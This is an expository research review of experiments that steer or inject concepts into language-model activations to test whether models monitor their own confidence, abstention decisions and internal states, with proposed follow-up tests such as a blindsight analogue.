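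Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence fits a second-order account. Six summaries of the probabilities the model gave its answer tokens explained only 10% of the variation in ratings, and the line-break activations explained another 38%. Steering before the answer had no effect, which suggests that the rating does not simply reuse the state that produced the answer.

The extra 38% is not necessarily an evaluation of the answer, though. The average token probability separated right from wrong answers slightly better than the ratings did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71). In Kumaran's later work on commitment, the part of stated confidence that answer probability could not explain barely predicted correctness. Token probabilities are also a poor measure of the evidence behind a free-form answer, because they depend on how common the answer's words are.

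The model may read the question and answer and judge whether they fit, as it could with anybody's answer. This is similar to rating a colleague's decision, the comparison Fleming and Daw use, so it could count as second-order in their sense, but it would not show that the model monitors how it reached its own answer. The experimenter could test this by showing the model another model's answers and checking whether the same vector, at the same line break, has the same effect.

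### Steering the decision to abstain

Steering a model before it answers does change its behavior when the next token is the decision. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers gave Gemma 3 27B a set of 500 questions, each with four possible answers and an option to abstain, and steered its activations at the last token of the prompt. The model abstained less often when they raised its confidence and more often when they lowered it, much as stimulating a monkey's visual cortex changes how often the monkey takes a sure reward.

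This vector came from two groups of correct answers, which differed in how far the model's confidence in its best answer exceeded its confidence in abstaining. In the high-confidence group, confidence averaged 64% for the best answer and 12% for abstaining. In the low-confidence group, the averages were 29% and 27%. The vector may therefore represent a tendency to avoid abstaining (option 5) as well as confidence in an answer.

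The researchers attribute the effect of steering mainly to probability moving from the abstention option to the real answers, and not to a new rule for turning confidence into abstention. But the model always gave the option with the highest probability, so moving probability away from "abstain" is almost the same as abstaining less often. Their analysis therefore does little to separate confidence from a preference about abstaining.

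Kumaran steered Gemma 4 31B with a vector specific to stated confidence, which changed whether the model later kept an answer it had already given. Activations recorded just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted that decision. The direction that predicted the decision was almost orthogonal to the one that predicted whether the answer was correct.

If moving a model's activations along a direction changes how readily it commits to an answer, but that direction carries little information about whether the answer is correct, the effect looks like a shift in the model's criterion for answering. As Kumaran argues, stated confidence and abstention seem to share an internal state, but that state could be a general level of caution.

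### Stated confidence and solving ability

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested three smaller models. They asked each model to rate how likely it was to solve a problem, without letting it try, and added one of several notes that encouraged high or low ratings. They compared activations for the same problem under high and low ratings. Using the same problem keeps difficulty constant, but the resulting vector may represent which number to give more than how sure the model is.

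For mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 45% without steering, 86% with the strongest positive steering and 18% with the strongest negative steering. A vector built from mathematics problems also changed stated confidence on trivia questions. The added vectors were much larger than those in the Gemma experiment, at up to 75% of the typical activation length, and the researchers added them throughout the model's reply.

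Miao and Ungar also looked for the direction in the activations that best predicted how often a model solved a problem. It was nearly perpendicular to the direction that best predicted stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Two random directions in such a large space would usually be nearly perpendicular too, so this mainly shows a lack of overlap. They also compared sets of ten directions, which were about as far apart as random sets. The models' activations therefore contained information about their chances of success that their stated confidence hardly reflected.

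The researchers used this information to correct the ratings. A separate program estimated each model's chance of success from its activations, and the researchers chose a steering strength to bring the rating in line with that estimate. In Llama, this reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points. The ratings became more useful, but the evaluation came from the researchers' program rather than from the model.

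### Did accuracy stay the same?

| When the researchers steered the model | What changed | Could accuracy change? |
|---|---|---|
| After the answer, before the rating | Stated confidence | No, the prompt already contained the answer |
| Just before it answered or abstained | Abstention | Yes, steering could also change the answer |
| Before it stood by an earlier answer or abstained | Abstention | No, it had already answered |
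| While it rated a problem without solving it | Stated confidence | No, it solved the problem in a separate run |
| While it rated and solved a problem together | Stated confidence | Yes, and it fell |

Stimulating a person's prefrontal cortex during a trial could change their accuracy, so it is informative when accuracy stays the same. In three of these five designs, accuracy could not have changed. Those three show that experimenters can change a model's confidence separately from its accuracy, but not that the model has separate mechanisms for answering and for rating its confidence. In the one design where Miao and Ungar report steering a model as it solved problems, accuracy fell further the more they changed its confidence.

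An experimenter could match the human experiment more closely by steering the model before it chooses between two answers, then having it rate its confidence in the choice. The experimenter would pick a vector that doesn't change the logit difference between the answers, then check that steering changes neither the individual answers nor the percentage correct. If the confidence ratings changed, the experimenter would test whether they still separated right answers from wrong ones.

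### Reporting an injected concept

A more direct test of self-monitoring is to ask a model whether someone has changed its activations. Lindsey (2026) tried this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The vector to inject for a word such as "dust" was the model's activations after "Tell me about dust" minus the average for other words. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

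Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own output. The standard Claude models never reported an injection in 100 trials where nothing was injected. Injecting the same concepts did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which is evidence against a general bias towards agreeing.

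Random vectors had to be about four times as strong as the concept vectors before the model reported any, and even then it reported only 9 of 100. It may therefore notice some disturbances that have no recognisable meaning.

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's report of its internal state must be accurate, depend on that state, and not rely on the model reading its own output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state before it says so. Lindsey's evidence that the model meets the last criterion is indirect. It comes from asking the model a yes-or-no question that it could not answer from the concept alone.

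### Does the model know where the change came from?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that evidence of introspection must meet two conditions. One is privileged access, meaning the report depends on internal states and could not come from the input alone. The other is second-order computation, meaning the model represents something about its own representations, for example that an answer was a guess.

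Some earlier experiments fail the first condition. In one, models learned from examples to predict how strongly their own activations favoured a fact they knew over a false claim in the prompt. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time, while a simple classifier given only the model's input codes for two names from the question was right 57% of the time. The task therefore did not require access to the model's later activations. Confidence ratings have the same weakness when a model could base them on how hard a question looks.

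Concept injection meets the first condition because the text never changes. Singh and colleagues object that an injection also makes the model's state unusual, and that Lindsey's experiment cannot show whether the model detects the injection or the unusual state. They added a control in which they left the activations untouched but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and had to mention it constantly.

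When the only choices were "injection" and "nothing", Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 11% of real injections and 49% of these prompts. That comparison is harsh, because neither choice describes a manipulative prompt. The researchers therefore also offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. With one wording of the task, Llama 3.1 70B responded as follows:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
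|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

The model was poor at telling the two manipulations apart, but it may have had some ability to do so. When it reported a manipulation, it chose "injection" 52% of the time after an injection and 38% of the time after a manipulative prompt. The results varied widely between concepts, and with another wording its answers were near chance.

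Singh and colleagues also injected the vector at a different depth from Lindsey. They used the layer at which each model detected injections best, which was layer 2 for Llama 3.1 70B, whereas Opus 4.1 did best about two thirds of the way through its layers. A change near the input may act much like a changed word, which would make the two manipulations harder to distinguish. Lindsey also found that Claude models could often name a concept injected over a sentence and still copy out the sentence correctly, so they had not simply mistaken the injection for text.

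Singh and colleagues acknowledge that passing the three-way test would not establish second-order computation either. Suppose injection makes an activation vector longer, and a simple detector outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the vector exceeds some length. The detector's reports could be accurate even if the model represented nothing about its own processing. Better evidence would be a signal that responds to several kinds of abnormal processing, that the model uses to control its behaviour, and that experimenters can separate from cues such as vector length.

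### The parts that produce the report

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of three open-weight models as they reported concepts injected into their activations. The prompt listed ten labelled words. The researchers injected a concept at one of the words or did nothing, and the model had to answer with that word's label or "none". They scored only the first token of the reply, using the logits.

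Averaged over six kinds of label, the models named the right position on 44% to 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for a random choice among the ten. They correctly answered "none" on 63% to 89% of untouched prompts. Results varied widely between kinds of label. With digits in shuffled order, Llama 3.1 8B answered "none" on only 13% of untouched prompts. The researchers used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so the success rates would probably be lower for concepts chosen at random.

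Injecting random vectors of equal length left accuracy below chance, so the size of the disturbance alone was not enough to produce high accuracy. Accuracy was also low when a word in the list was replaced with the concept word and nothing was injected.

The researchers then traced the reports to two groups of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. A group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change. One or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it named. In one test, the researchers set the gate heads to their values from an injection at one position and the router heads to their values from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position on 3% to 5%.

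Zou and colleagues answer the objection about unusual states by arguing that detecting an internal anomaly is a form of introspection, as long as the report depends on the internal change and does not merely translate it into words. Their models meet that definition. But attention heads also pick out distinctive tokens in ordinary text, and finding an altered activation among ten may use the same ability. Singh and colleagues require that the model represent the change as a change in its own processing, and the gate and router heads show only how the model produces its report.

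### Training models to report altered values

Training can produce accurate self-reports that do not depend on the quantity they describe. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report internal values such as the activation of a single unit. After ordinary training, the reports matched the natural values well. But when the researchers replaced a value while the model was running, the reports often did not change to match. In late layers, and at tokens well before the question, the reports were no better than chance. The models had learned to estimate the value from other information that usually correlated with it, which the researchers call causal bypass.

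Their solution was to alter the values during training as well. The model then had to minimise

w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on altered values) + a penalty for drifting from the original model

where w sets the balance between the two errors. The reports then followed altered values much better and remained accurate for natural ones, with the largest gains over ordinary training on unfamiliar kinds of text. The ability did not extend to units or layers outside the training set.

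| Reports follow natural values | Reports follow altered values | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model infers the value from something else |
| No | Yes | The model detects the alteration but does not read the natural value |
| Yes | Yes | The report depends on the value itself |

The same test would work for confidence. A model trained to state well-calibrated confidence might learn to rely on how hard a question looks and ignore its evidence on that question. The experimenter could steer the model to change its logit difference and check whether its stated confidence changed accordingly. A model that passed could still be a first-order observer that reads its evidence accurately. Tang and colleagues likewise say they are testing for first-order awareness, which does not require the model to represent its own representations.

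### A counterpart to blindsight

To imitate blindsight, an experimenter would remove something from the activations so that the model answered as accurately as before but lost its confidence. Suppose u is a direction of length 1 that predicts confidence ratings, and m is the average value of r · u over many questions. The experimenter replaces r with

r + (m − r · u)u

For every question, this intervention sets the activation along direction u to its average and leaves all other directions unchanged. The experimenter has to apply it both while the model answers and while it rates its confidence, because a change made only after the answer cannot affect accuracy.

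A fall in average confidence would not be enough, because the model might only have become more cautious. The table uses the same observer as the brain-stimulation example, with mean evidence of 0.75, a standard deviation of 1 and confidence cutoffs at −1 and 1.

| Change | Correct answers | High confidence after correct answers | High confidence after errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 52% | 18% |
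| Confidence cutoff doubles | 77% | 14% | 1% |
| Ratings lose all contact with the evidence | 77% | 11% | 11% |

The last two rows have the same accuracy and the same overall share of high ratings, about 11%, but only the last row shows a failure of evaluation. The experimenter should therefore use the full rating scale to measure how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Another way to remove the cutoff is to show the damaged model two of its answers and ask which is more likely to be right, as in the test proposed for patients.

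The damage might also stop the model from using the rating scale at all. The experimenter could check this by asking it to rate something unrelated to its own answers, such as the chance that a die lands above two. Removing random directions with as much variation as u should have little effect, and restoring u alone should bring the ratings back. The logit difference should still separate right answers from wrong ones, which would confirm that the evidence behind the choice was intact.

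Kumaran and colleagues ran part of this test on Gemma. One layer at a time, they replaced all the activations at the line break after the answer with their average, which partly disrupted the ratings. Doing the same at the next token had no effect. The answers were already in the prompt, and they measured how much the ratings changed but not how well the ratings still separated correct answers from incorrect ones. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, averaging the activations at the line break had no effect, probably because information about confidence was also present throughout the reasoning.

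They also replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which lowered Gemma's confidence to the lowest level, and then restored some of the original activations. Restoring those at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, and restoring those at the next token recovered none.

When Zou and colleagues reset the gate heads to their values from an untouched prompt, the models answered "none" much more often, even when the router heads still carried the location of the injection. This also partly resembles a patient who denies seeing a light but can point to it. The experimenter could ignore the logit for "none" and check whether the correct position still had the highest logit of the ten positions.

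A cautious criterion could also produce that result, as it can in patients. To rule this out, the experimenter would compare the logit for "none" on prompts with and without an injection. If resetting the gate heads raised that logit equally in both cases, the reset would only have made the model's criterion for reporting a change stricter. If the logit no longer differed between the two cases, the reset would have removed the information the model needed to distinguish them.
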